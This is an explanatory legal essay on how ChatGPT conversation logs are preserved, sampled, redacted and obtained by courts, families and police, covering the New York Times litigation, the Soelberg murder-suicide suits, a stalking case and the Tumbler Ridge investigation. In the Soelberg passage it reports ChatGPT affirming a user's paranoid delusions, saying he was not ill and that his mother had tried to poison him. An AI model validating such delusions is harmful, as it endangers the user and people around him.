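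In January 2025 the publishers asked Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who manages discovery in the case, to order OpenAI to keep all its conversation logs. She refused, but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would do so without an order. The publishers asked again on 12 May, citing figures that suggested the volume of deleted chats was significant.

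Wang's *Order* (2025) came the next day and is less than two pages long. It directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" until further notice, even if the user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

Wang explained her reasoning further three days later, when she declined to reconsider. People who used ChatGPT to get round a newspaper's paywall might be more likely to delete their chats, so a sample of the surviving chats would make the practice look rarer than it was. Suppose one conversation in a million reproduces an article, and users delete half of those but only a tenth of the rest. A sample of 20 million surviving chats would then contain about 11 such conversations instead of 20. The same bias could affect research into self-harm, if people tend to delete conversations they are ashamed of.

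OpenAI (2025) objected on 3 June to Sidney Stein, the district judge in charge of the case. It argued that the order served no useful purpose, because it already kept tens of billions of conversations and the publishers had no evidence that anyone was deleting conversations to hide evidence. It said that at least 99.994% of the data would be irrelevant to the publishers' claims by their own estimate, and that keeping it would take months of engineering and break promises to users. OpenAI also complained that Wang had acted before it could answer the letter of 12 May, which it said had falsely accused it of destroying data in response to events in the lawsuit.

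The complaint about missing evidence is partly circular, since only the deleted chats could show whether deleted chats were different, and they would normally be gone within 30 days. Wang had the two sides compare a sample of chats marked for deletion with the others. The publishers describe the result in their 2026 motion, but it is blacked out in the public copy. OpenAI had a better argument against applying the order to its business API, because API customers can't delete individual logs under the standard 30-day policy and so couldn't hide evidence that way. Wang kept the order in place for the API anyway, and Stein later rejected OpenAI's objection.

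The order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, along with most API traffic. It excluded ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, and it did not require OpenAI to start keeping logs for customers with zero data retention.

OpenAI told Stein that it had been able to preserve the text of prompts and answers, which is most of what a copyright case needs. Someone investigating a death would also want the rest of the activity log, and an order for "output log data" may not save all of it. The fields that are kept may also be hard to interpret. The publishers say OpenAI told them in March 2025 that it had no documents explaining what all the fields in its conversation logs meant.

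### What OpenAI still had to keep

The Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which both sides agreed to in October, ended, as of 26 September, OpenAI's general duty to keep newly deleted chat logs. The duty had lasted 136 days. OpenAI must still keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

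The exception avoids some of the conflict with European privacy law described earlier. It depends on where the request came from, so it covers an American who deleted a chat while visiting Paris in July 2025 but not a Londoner who did the same in Chicago.

OpenAI also agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts associated with about 90 web domains listed by the publishers, wherever the requests come from. Most of the domains look like small news sites, and the publishers presumably suspect that some of them use ChatGPT to rework the publishers' articles. A targeted hold like this affects far fewer people than the original order did, but it works only if the lawyers already know whom to look for.

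OpenAI describes the remaining store as a limited set of data from April to September 2025. It probably starts in April because chats deleted up to 30 days before the order were still on OpenAI's servers. Only a small legal and security team can open the store, and only to meet legal obligations.

The preserved logs could still matter to someone outside the copyright case. If a man in Ohio deleted a conversation in June 2025 and died the following week, a copy may exist long after OpenAI would normally have erased it. But OpenAI is keeping that copy because of the publishers' claims and may be free to erase it when their case ends, so the man's family would be wise to mention these preserved logs specifically in their own preservation letter.

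### From 1.4 billion conversations to 20 million

OpenAI compresses old conversations and stores them offline, where staff can search by date and a few other details but not by content. Staff would have to decompress billions of files to find every chat that mentions the New York Times, so both sides accepted that they would have to work from a sample.

The publishers and OpenAI disagreed about how many conversations to include in the sample. On 20 May 2025 the publishers proposed more than 1.4 billion, and in June OpenAI offered 20 million. The publishers then asked Wang for 120 million, covering December 2022 to November 2024, but settled for 20 million. In August they chose the conversations from a list that did not show their content, and OpenAI began unpacking them.

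In October a disagreement emerged over what the two sides had agreed. The publishers expected to receive all 20 million conversations, while OpenAI (2025) maintained that the sample was only a pool in which to search for relevant ones. It proposed using search terms and matching strings of words to find conversations connected with the publishers' articles. For the rest, it would supply no text, only labels from automated classifiers, such as what kind of task the user wanted help with.

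The publishers and their expert had estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations were relevant, or 200 to 1,200 in a sample of 20 million. Even if the irrelevant share is rounded to 99.99%, only 2,000 are relevant. OpenAI's proposal would have spared millions of people from having their chats read by lawyers they have no connection to.

Wang nevertheless ordered OpenAI in November to produce the whole sample. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that she found OpenAI had not explained how users' privacy was at risk given the protective order, which limits who may see evidence and what they may do with it. When she refused to reconsider on 3 December, she added that even chats with no news content were relevant to OpenAI's defence. OpenAI argues that its use of the articles was fair, partly because people use ChatGPT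 for many other things. If it plans to argue that to a jury, the publishers should be able to check what those other things are.

There is also a statistical reason for this. Suppose OpenAI hands over 500 conversations that its search found to contain newspaper text. The publishers can't tell from those whether the search missed another 500 in which ChatGPT closely paraphrased an article using words the search didn't match. To find out, they need at least some of the rejected conversations. They wouldn't necessarily need all 20 million, and a random sample of perhaps 100,000 rejected conversations might have been a reasonable compromise.

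Wang also relied on a California case where Anthropic had to produce a sample of five million records to music publishers. OpenAI objected that Anthropic had volunteered to hand over its whole sample, so the California court did not have to weigh the privacy of users whose records would otherwise have been left out. The distinction is fair, and the case shows how one company's choice in discovery can weaken another's position.

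Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. As a district judge, he could overturn them only if they were clearly wrong or contrary to law, so he wasn't deciding the question afresh. Data Privacy and Security Insider reports that he found no authority requiring a judge to choose the least burdensome form of discovery. A judge in another case could therefore still prefer something like OpenAI's narrower proposal.

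Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that on 9 March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, all from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text. These logs are useful for comparing the system before and after the change, but they provide little evidence of how often the later version repeated articles.

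### The users who were not in court

None of the people who wrote these conversations had a lawyer representing them in court. OpenAI argued that they had no stake in the case and no opportunity to object to the disclosure of their finances, immigration problems or intimate letters. An outsider had tried to join the case to oppose the preservation order but failed on procedural grounds. OpenAI also accused the court of a double standard, because Wang had refused to make the Times hand over its employees' logs from an internal tool built on OpenAI's models.

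The judges accepted that the users' interests were "sincere" but considered them adequately protected. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* lists the three protections Wang cited: the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details, and the protective order. OpenAI had also relied on *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, a case about secretly recorded phone calls. According to the National Law Review, Stein replied that ChatGPT users, unlike people whose phones are tapped, "voluntarily submitted their communications" to the company.

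That distinction is partly reasonable, since people who send messages to a company know that it receives them. But someone who asks a chatbot about a rash has not agreed to let a newspaper's experts read the question. The three protections are a better answer to that concern, and they need to work well because a user whose details leaked from this sample would probably never learn the source.

News Plaintiffs (2025) called the privacy argument a pretext. The users' privacy interest is real, but OpenAI is a poor choice to be their only advocate because it has its own interest in withholding the logs. A court could appoint someone independent to speak for absent users, much as a bankruptcy court can appoint a consumer privacy ombudsman. That person might have pressed for the random check of rejected chats described above, which neither side had much incentive to propose.

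### Removing names, and removing too much

To prepare the sample, OpenAI retrieved and unpacked the conversations, then ran them through software that finds and masks identifying details. Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI employee who testified for the company, had estimated that one engineer spending a fifth of their working time on the task would need three to four weeks to mask 20 million conversations.

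The software was meant to remove details such as names, contact information and identifying numbers. OpenAI warned that it was not designed to remove private facts that don't identify anyone by themselves. For example, it could remove a trader's name from a conversation but leave in the secret trading strategy.

Such facts can also identify someone when combined. Suppose a chat reveals that the writer lives in a town of 40,000, works as a nurse and has young twins. If one resident in 100 is a nurse and one in 200 has young twins, and the two are unrelated, about two people in the town fit. A third detail, such as a recent divorce, could show which of them wrote the chat, though a colleague might recognize the writer without it.

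People can sometimes be identified from search logs even after their names are removed. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with numbers in place of names, and New York Times reporters used them to track down a woman in Georgia. In its November objection, OpenAI (2025) cited a well-known article on such failures of anonymization, the law professor Paul Ohm's *Broken Promises of Privacy* (2010). Chatbot conversations tend to reveal more than searches do, because people explain their circumstances. But AOL put its data on the open internet, while the publishers' lawyers and experts work under a protective order. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* also describes access controls intended to stop the Times from copying or printing data that isn't directly relevant. The more serious risk may be that someone steals the data or breaks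 the rules.

OpenAI could reduce the risk by masking more, but this makes the logs less useful. The sample of 20 million conversations it produced on 15 December 2025 contained more than 19 billion redactions, an average of about 950 per conversation. At a hearing a month later, Wang used a figure of 15.4 million logs and put the average at over a thousand per log. OpenAI explained that it had added to its usual AI redaction tool, and elsewhere it had described the redactions as "intentionally robust". Wang told the company that it had made the data "unusable" after months of fighting over it.

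OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions on 22 January 2026, about a week before the deadline for gathering facts. The publishers say even this version hides many of their names and web addresses. If a tool masks the name of every organisation, a search for "New York Times" will miss even a conversation that reproduces a whole article.

The problem would be worse in a study of physical harm. A tool that removes too many numbers might mask the dose of a drug, and one that removes dates might hide how long a user had been in crisis. Courts could reduce this risk by having a neutral expert test the software on a few thousand conversations before a company applies it to millions. In this case, the publishers discovered the fault after most of their time had passed.

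### The sanctions motion

On 9 July 2026 the publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI for its conduct in discovery. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) quotes Steven Lieberman, the lawyer for the Daily News and seven sister papers, as saying the company had been "making misrepresentations" for two years. The motion is one side's account, and many of its key passages are blacked out.

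The publishers allege that OpenAI destroyed almost all its API logs and billions of ChatGPT conversations after the Times sued. They also allege that it compressed tens of billions more, which made them impossible to search. Compression makes evidence harder to reach but doesn't destroy it, and OpenAI unpacked 20 million compressed conversations for the sample. The difference matters because Rule 37(e) deals only with evidence that is lost for good.

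It is harder to say whether OpenAI was wrong to delete logs before May 2025. The publishers argue that the duty to preserve evidence began when the Times sued, if not before. Wang refused in January 2025 to make OpenAI keep everything, so it would be odd to punish the company for not doing so in the months that followed. But her refusal didn't cancel the ordinary duty to keep relevant material. The publishers' strongest argument is that OpenAI could have searched each month's logs for their articles before deleting the rest.

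The publishers also claim that OpenAI kept deleting logs after the order of 13 May, and that Monaco's testimony shows it took no steps to comply. That seems too strong, because in the stipulation that ended the order, the publishers themselves referred to "segregated data tables" that OpenAI had created in response to it. OpenAI may still have complied only in part. At a hearing in February 2026, Wang said there was an "ongoing issue" about whether it had obeyed.

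According to the motion, OpenAI had to replace more than a million of the 20 million conversations in the sample, about 5%, because it had deleted them before production. It replaced another 731,402 because of a processing error. The motion also gives this second group as 5%, but it is under 4% of the sample. Some of the deletions may have happened after 26 September, when the general order no longer applied, but by then OpenAI knew which conversations the publishers had chosen and should have kept them.

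Replacing a million conversations with a million others would hardly affect an estimate if the deleted ones were typical, but it could if they were unusual. The publishers' expert thinks the final sample contains too few conversations in which ChatGPT fetched live web pages, the ones most likely to draw on recent news.

The most damaging allegation concerns logs that still existed. In May 2025 Monaco stated in a sworn declaration that OpenAI had no way to search a large set of conversations for specific content and would have to design one. The publishers say that by June 2023 OpenAI had already collected 78 million conversations, with identifying details removed, for Project Giraffe, an internal effort to measure and block "regurgitation", ChatGPT's word-for-word repetition of text it was trained on. They say that Monaco admitted at a second deposition, in April 2026, that the company could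 search such sets. The 78 million conversations and another set of 10 million appear to be the 88 million logs that Wang ordered OpenAI to produce in March 2026.

OpenAI had argued that these sets were incomplete and unrepresentative copies of data from the same pool as the 20 million. In May 2026 it added that the publishers had been able to inspect the 78 million since April 2025, on a machine it had set up for examining training data. The publishers reply that even OpenAI didn't seem to know this when it opposed their request for the set.

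Searching 78 million prepared conversations is a much smaller job than searching tens of billions of compressed ones, so Monaco's statement about the full archive may have been accurate. But the two sides spent more than eight months arguing over a sample on the understanding that preparing one would be slow and costly. A judge would surely have wanted to know that 78 million de-identified conversations already existed. OpenAI's conduct at Monaco's first deposition doesn't help its case either. Wang had already found that its lawyers' objections "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning, and ordered Monaco to testify again.

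The publishers want the court to stop OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations and to make it pay their costs. They also want the court to find that ChatGPT's logs contain substantial and systematic copying of their work, tell the jury so, and forbid OpenAI from arguing otherwise. That finding would settle much of their claim about ChatGPT's answers without their having to prove it from the logs.

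In August, OpenAI called the publishers' sanctions motion an "end run around proving their case" and said it had spent millions of dollars on one of the most complex productions in American legal history (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*, 2026). It also said the publishers had based their accusations on routine discovery practices and a distorted account of events (Mealey's, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion*, 2026).

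The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion. OpenAI's timeline of the case includes events up to the end of October 2026 and doesn't mention a ruling, though the company chooses what to put there. On 4 September, OpenAI asked Stein to decide the publishers' claims without a trial, in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). If he decides them in OpenAI's favour, no jury will hear about the deleted logs.

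### What 20 million conversations can show

Suppose a researcher used such a sample to study harm. If a chatbot encouraged self-harm in one conversation in a million, a random sample of 20 million would contain about 20 examples, though chance could easily make it 15 or 25. A researcher who found 20 could conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate was between about 0.6 and 1.5 per million, which is precise enough to show whether a safety update had cut the rate by three quarters.

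A sample can miss rarer harms entirely. If a harm occurs once per hundred million conversations, the expected number of examples is 0.2, and the chance of seeing even one is only 18%. Finding none would therefore be weak evidence that the harm never happens. It would show, with 95% confidence, that the rate was below about one in 6.7 million. With hundreds of millions of conversations a month, that still allows dozens of monthly cases.

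The table compares the three sample sizes from the publishers' case. The last column is based on an assumed full archive of 40 billion conversations, because OpenAI has said only that it keeps "tens of billions".

| Sample size | Expected cases at 1 per million | Expected cases at 1 per 100 million | Chance of seeing any at 1 per 100 million | Chance that it includes one particular conversation |
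|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 20 | 0.2 | 18% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 120 million | 120 | 1.2 | 70% | 1 in 333 |
| 1.4 billion | 1,400 | 14 | Almost 100% | 1 in 29 |

Someone also has to find the harmful conversations in the logs. If 20 million conversations included 20 harmful ones, a classifier that caught all 20 but wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 1,000 would produce about 20,000 false alarms. At five minutes each, people would need nearly 1,700 hours to read them. Some harms also leave no obvious sign in the text. If a user thanks the chatbot for advice that later puts them in hospital, the conversation looks much like one in which the advice did no harm.

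A sample is even less useful to one injured person. If they had 300 conversations with ChatGPT, a sample of 20 million would have about a 14% chance of including at least one of them and only about a 1% chance of including two or more. An investigator would need the whole sequence to see how the chatbot's replies changed over several months. Even if the right conversation were in the sample, de-identification would have removed the name that connects it to the person who died. A sample can be used to measure how often something happens, but reconstructing a particular person's case requires the records of that person's account.

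## How families, injured people and police obtain one person's conversations

The easiest way to get one account's records is for its owner to download them. If the owner has died, or is the person who did the harm, someone else has to request them, and the law treats families, injured people and police quite differently. Every route depends on the conversation still existing. The table lists the main ones, roughly in order of difficulty for a family.

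| Route | Who can use it | What they need | How long it takes | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export from the account | The user | The login and the linked email account | Usually hours or days | Chats the user hasn't deleted, with times |
| Unlocked device | Whoever lawfully has it | The passcode | Minutes | What the app displays, plus any screenshots and saved files |
| Request for a dead user's data | The user's personal representative | A death certificate, proof of appointment and usually proof that the user consented | Up to 60 days once the company has the papers | Account records; the text only with consent or a court's direction |
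| Discovery | A party to a lawsuit | Relevance, and enough detail to find the account | Days in an emergency, otherwise months or years | Whatever the judge orders, which can include safety records |
| Warrant or production order | Police | A judge's approval, based on evidence of a crime | Days or weeks | Account details and the text for a stated period |

### Exports and unlocked devices

A ChatGPT user can request an export in the app's settings, and OpenAI emails a download link that expires after 24 hours. The file contains timestamped conversations, so a lawyer can search months of chats for a phrase. The export is better evidence than screenshots, which show only what somebody chose to capture, but it leaves out deleted chats and most of the activity log, including the filter scores.

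A relative who has a dead person's phone can often use the same export feature if the phone also receives the dead person's email. It makes sense to request the export before doing anything else in the app, because even one new message could change the memory notes.

It is less clear whether the relative is allowed to log in to the dead person's account. An executor normally has authority over a dead person's belongings, and in most US states that includes digital files stored on a phone. But OpenAI stores ChatGPT conversations on its own servers, and logging in as someone else may breach the terms of use. A prosecutor is very unlikely to charge grieving parents over it. The company's lawyers are more likely to suggest later that somebody altered the account, so it helps if the family writes down who opened it and when.

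### What an executor may see

A personal representative, such as an executor, has legal authority to act for someone who has died. Most US states, including California and Connecticut, use a 2015 model law, the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act (RUFADAA), to decide what this person may see. It replaced a 2014 version that gave executors much wider access, which technology companies and privacy groups had opposed.

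Under RUFADAA, a representative can get the contents of a dead person's communications only if the person consented or a court directs the company to disclose them. A user can consent through an online tool, if the company offers one, or in a will. Instructions given through the tool override those in the will. If the user left no instructions, the company's terms of service apply.

The representative sends a written request with a death certificate, proof of appointment and evidence of the consent. The company can also ask for proof that the account belonged to the dead person and for certain court findings. It then has 60 days to comply. It doesn't have to hand over anything the user deleted, even if a copy is still on its servers. An executor could therefore not have used RUFADAA to get the chat deleted on 1 March in the earlier example, however quickly they acted.

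Without consent, the representative gets a catalogue of communications but not their contents. For email, the catalogue shows whom the person wrote to and when. For a chatbot, the correspondent would always be the same, but the times could still show that the person had been talking to it until four in the morning for weeks.

Few adults mention chat logs in their wills, and in most states people under 18 can't make a will. A teenager who dies will almost never have left the consent that RUFADAA requires, so the parents would have to persuade a court to order disclosure.

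Companies could make this easier. Google has a tool that lets users name people who will receive chosen data if the account goes unused for a set time. Microsoft requires a subpoena or court order before it will consider releasing a dead user's personal data. In its guidance on civil requests, OpenAI (2026) directs users who want their own data to its privacy policy and help centre, and tells private parties who want someone else's data to use legal process. An executor doesn't clearly belong to either group. A setting that let users choose who may read their chats after they die would count as an online tool under RUFADAA and could settle the matter in advance for those who used it.

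### The Stored Communications Act

RUFADAA limits the disclosure of contents because of an older federal law, the Stored Communications Act of 1986. Under that Act, the companies it covers "shall not knowingly divulge to any person or entity" the contents of a communication (quoted in Didwania, 2023, *A Response to Professor Wexler*). The Act makes exceptions for consent, police with a warrant and life-threatening emergencies, but not for civil lawsuits. The law professor Rebecca Wexler has argued that people accused of crimes must be able to subpoena contents for their defence. Didwania replies that the Act's wording rules this out, and wrote in 2023 that nobody had yet found a way around that wording.

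An executor may be able to consent on a dead user's behalf. In 2017 Massachusetts's highest court reached that conclusion in a dispute over a dead man's Yahoo emails. But consent under the Act permits a company to disclose the contents without requiring it to.

No court seems to have settled whether the Stored Communications Act applies to chatbots. The Act covers electronic communication services and remote computing services. According to doc.surf's *Stored Communications Act*, the first gives users "the ability to send or receive" electronic communications, and the second offers the public computer storage or processing. Congress was thinking of early email and of firms that rented time on other people's computers.

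The case that the Act covers chatbots is fairly strong. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) notes that courts have treated data passing between a person and a website as electronic communications for more than 20 years, even though no human is at the other end. Search queries have counted as contents, and a prompt closely resembles one. Stephanie Pell and Rick Salgado, who have proposed reforms to the Act, argue from its legislative history that a communication needs no second party. The lawyers on a panel described in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* also thought many chatbots probably fall into both categories.

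Federal agents seem to agree. In 2025, an agent in Maine cited the Act when applying for a warrant for a ChatGPT user's records. Pfefferkorn takes this as a sign of the government's view but admits the agent may simply have copied the language from an email warrant.

A message to a website can be an electronic communication without making the website's owner a communication service. In 2005 a federal court in New York held that the airline JetBlue did not become a communication service just because customers could send it information online. They were communicating with JetBlue, not using it to communicate with each other as they would use an email provider. A ChatGPT user is arguably in the same position. The answer may then depend on whether ChatGPT is a remote computing service, which seems the more natural description.

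A California murder case has made one restriction on that category important. Adrian Pina, charged with killing his brother Samuel, wanted material from Samuel's social media accounts for his defence. In 2024 the California Court of Appeal ruled that the Act did not protect this material, because Meta and Snap can access and use their customers' data for their own business purposes. EFF, a digital rights group, called the ruling dangerous and asked the California Supreme Court to reverse it. The Supreme Court agreed to review the case in September 2024 and had received all the written arguments by January 2025, according to GMSR's *Snap, Inc. v. Superior Court*, but does not appear to have ruled yet.

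If the ruling stands, ChatGPT could easily fall outside the Act too, since OpenAI trains its models on the chats of users who allow it. Users who had switched training off might have more protection than those who never looked at the settings. Losing the Act's protection would make it easier for bereaved families and injured strangers to subpoena conversations, but also for hostile litigants such as an ex-husband.

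A court ruling that a chatbot belongs to neither of the federal Act's two categories could also change what an executor sees. RUFADAA uses those categories to define the contents of a communication, so the chatbot's logs would arguably be ordinary digital assets, like stored photographs, which a representative can get unless the user prohibited it. A ruling that weakened the privacy of living users could therefore give a dead teenager's parents the whole conversation.

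### Demanding logs in a lawsuit

If someone is suing the user, the simplest way to get the chats is to demand them from the user. The Stored Communications Act restricts providers, not users, so a judge can still order a user to export their conversations and hand them over. OpenAI's guidance encourages litigants to seek the chats from the user, and the company may object to a request from someone who hasn't tried that first.

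Anyone who still needs OpenAI's copy has to serve a subpoena or order from a state court in Santa Clara or the federal court for northern California. A plaintiff in Ohio, for example, must first have a California court adopt the Ohio subpoena. For users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, the demand goes to OpenAI's Irish company. The demand should specify the records, the period and the account. It should preferably identify the account by email address, because OpenAI may be unable to find it from a name or phone number alone, but a person injured by a stranger may not know the stranger's email address.

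OpenAI also tells users about a demand before disclosing their data, when this is legal and appropriate. This fairly gives them a chance to object. *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (The Law Reporters, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a New York judge blocked a subpoena for someone's ChatGPT records because the chats were protected legal research. But a violent user could react to the notice in other ways, such as deleting the chats, so the lawyer should first get OpenAI to promise to preserve them.

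A stalking victim in California quickly got an order for her ex-boyfriend's ChatGPT logs. He had used ChatGPT to write fake psychological reports about her and sent them to her family and colleagues, according to Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026). OpenAI's systems had banned him in August 2025 for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. The company rejected his appeal, then changed its decision the next day and apologised to him. When the woman reported him in November, OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling", but she heard nothing more.

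Police arrested him in January 2026 on charges that included making bomb threats. On 8 April a court ordered his release because the state had taken too long to move him from jail to a mental health facility. The woman had seen a screenshot showing a conversation titled "Violence list expansion", but she couldn't tell from the title whether she was on the list. Her lawyers asked OpenAI for his full logs on the day of the release order. OpenAI agreed to suspend his account but did not offer the logs.

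She sued on 9 April. Four days later, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to give the man's chat logs to her lawyers by 17 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). That deadline was nine days after her lawyers' first request. The judge also kept the account locked until a hearing on 6 May.

The order came quickly largely because she was in danger. California judges consider both a plaintiff's chance of winning and the harm she may suffer while she waits, and a strong showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other. Unless the man consented, the order is hard to reconcile with the view that the Stored Communications Act covers ChatGPT. But a temporary order from an emergency hearing is weak authority on such a difficult question.

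### Two estates and one set of chats

Suzanne Adams's estate has waited much longer. Adams, who was 83, lived in Greenwich, Connecticut, with her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker. In early August 2025 he beat and strangled her, then killed himself. Police found them two days later, after a neighbour asked for a welfare check.

Soelberg had been talking to ChatGPT for months about a conspiracy against him. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over 'paranoid delusions'* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) describes several hours of YouTube videos in which he scrolls through the conversations. ChatGPT told him that he was not mentally ill and that a printer in the house was a surveillance device. It also affirmed his belief that his mother and a friend had tried to poison him through his car's vents. None of the public chats discuss him killing his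 mother or himself.

First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, Microsoft and others in San Francisco on 11 December 2025. It was the first lawsuit to link a chatbot to a homicide. The bank alleges that OpenAI refused to give it the full chat history. OpenAI cited a separate confidentiality agreement, according to Dataconomy's *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT drove man to murder his mother and kill himself* (2025). Such an agreement could explain why OpenAI wouldn't hand over the chats voluntarily, but a private agreement doesn't normally block a discovery demand.

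The missing conversations could help either side. The bank's case would be much stronger if ChatGPT discussed Soelberg's mother with him on the day he killed her. It would be weaker if he had stopped using ChatGPT a week earlier, or if ChatGPT had urged him to see a doctor in a chat he never filmed. In Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* (2025), Jay Edelson, a lawyer for the estate, was confident about what the logs would contain, but his client says it had not received them.

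Adams's estate is in a weak position because she never used ChatGPT. The bank representing her estate can't use RUFADAA, which helps only the user's representatives, and it can't consent on Soelberg's behalf under the Stored Communications Act. OpenAI's terms treat conversations as belonging to the user, which gives Soelberg's estate another argument but doesn't help Adams's. The bank can only ask a court for the conversations, and unlike the stalking victim, it can't argue that someone will be hurt if the judge makes it wait.

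Soelberg's estate filed a separate suit in federal court on 29 December 2025. Its administrator, Emily Lyons, has the legal standing that the bank lacks. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that the state case is about whether ChatGPT contributed to Adams's death, and the federal case is about Soelberg's suicide. OpenAI asked the federal judge to halt the federal case because of the state one. He refused on 13 April 2026 because he doubted that the state case would resolve everything in the federal one, according to Hagens Berman, the law firm for Soelberg's estate.

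If Lyons obtains the full history, the bank could demand it from her instead of from OpenAI. But she might be reluctant to share any chat in which Soelberg planned the killing, because Adams's estate could have a claim against his estate for it. A protective order in the federal case could also prevent her from sharing the logs.

### The coordinated California cases

In California, a single judge can handle the pretrial stages of similar lawsuits from different counties. The plaintiffs in seven lawsuits against OpenAI over suicides and delusions asked for this, and San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) granted it on 3 February. The order covers twelve cases under the name ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, or JCCP 5431. The twelve include the Adams case and the suit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide. OpenAI supported the request, and the bank and Raine's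 father opposed it.

The order stayed all the cases until a judge was assigned to handle them together. Until then, the parties still had to negotiate in good faith over discovery requests they had already made, but nobody could file a discovery motion. The bank could keep asking OpenAI for Soelberg's chats, but it couldn't take the usual next step of asking a judge to compel OpenAI to produce them.

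Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update* reports that California's Judicial Council has since ordered the cases coordinated in San Francisco. New suits have been joining them. Tech Observer (2026) reports that Paul Hebert, who alleges that OpenAI ignored four notifications about suicide that he sent in 2025, filed a related complaint in May 2026. No public order appears to have followed on Soelberg's logs or those in the other coordinated cases. OpenAI may have produced some of these logs under confidentiality terms, without a public record.

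A single judge could write one set of rules for all the plaintiffs' logs. The rules could require OpenAI to include the model version, memory notes and filter scores with each conversation, and to explain what the fields mean. Users or the families of users who died brought at least eight of the twelve cases, so consent should be easy to obtain. Rules written for these plaintiffs might not help the bank, and the judge may have to decide its request separately.

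### What police can demand

US police who want the text of someone's chats normally get a warrant, which requires a judge to find probable cause that the records contain evidence of a crime. OpenAI's policy is to release users' content to police only with a warrant or its equivalent. xAI's policy also lists subpoenas and court orders, though the FBI used a warrant to get a suspect's prompts to Grok. Course slides from Stanford describe that investigation as a stalking case involving harassing messages and swatting, which is making a false report to send armed police to someone's home.

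Police have practical advantages over families. Under the Stored Communications Act, they can require a provider to preserve an account's records for 90 days, and can renew the requirement once, before a judge has seen any evidence. A judge can also forbid the provider from telling the user. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Digital Sneak and Peek*, these gag orders can last indefinitely, and the government often justifies them with standard phrases.

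The warrant in Maine identified the user by a known prompt and the answer it received, because investigators didn't know who he was. Pfefferkorn infers that OpenAI might also be able to list everyone who typed a particular prompt, and urges companies to refuse such requests. Otherwise, investigators could search millions of innocent people's questions for a suspicious one. But the same technique would help a family that had a screenshot and didn't know which account it came from.

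If chatbots fall outside the Stored Communications Act, whether police need a warrant would depend on the Constitution. Courts have traditionally held that people lose much of their Fourth Amendment protection for information they give to a company. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment*, the Supreme Court limited that rule in 2018, in a case where police had obtained 127 days of a man's phone location records without a warrant. Months of personal conversations with a chatbot seem at least as private as those records. But the Perkins Coie panel warned that users may have a weaker claim to privacy if their chats also pass through other companies' plug-ins.

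### Tumbler Ridge

The clearest public example of police seeking a dead person's chats comes from Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia, Canada. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home there. She then killed five pupils and an education assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged her ChatGPT account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to a lawsuit described by Bond (2026) in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police, and Altman later apologised for not telling them. She opened a second account, which the company says it discovered only after the shooting.

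The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) began with her devices, copying the data from one phone the day after the attack. On 15 February the FBI told them that OpenAI had located two ChatGPT accounts it believed were hers, according to CFJC Today's *Court documents reveal confusion around number of shooters in Tumbler Ridge killings* (2026). This was useful because a search of someone's phone may not turn up an account that the company banned eight months earlier. On 20 February the RCMP applied to search several phones, two laptops and some cameras.

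On 3 March Constable Jonathan Paquin spoke to a lawyer at OpenAI to learn how the company stores prompts and answers. On 6 March he applied for a production order, a Canadian court order that makes a company hand over records. A judge signed it the same day. OpenAI had 14 days to comply, so the records were due on 20 March, 38 days after the shooting. Paquin wrote in the application that, to the best of his knowledge, OpenAI was not under investigation.

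The delay could have meant losing evidence if OpenAI had kept nothing from the banned account, as its policy would have allowed. According to Paquin's application, the company still had relevant information in both accounts. OpenAI also banned the account while the judge in the New York Times case was barring it from erasing ChatGPT logs, so the text from June 2025 should have survived anyway. Without such an order, a family would have had to rely on the company having chosen to keep the text.

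A group of media organisations went to court to obtain the police applications and received hundreds of heavily redacted pages in August. CTV News' *Unsealed Tumbler Ridge documents highlight police response, investigation* (2026) reports that the order sought the name, date of birth, phone number, email address and billing details for each account. Another demand is blacked out but probably covers the conversations, given what Paquin had asked OpenAI's lawyer three days earlier.

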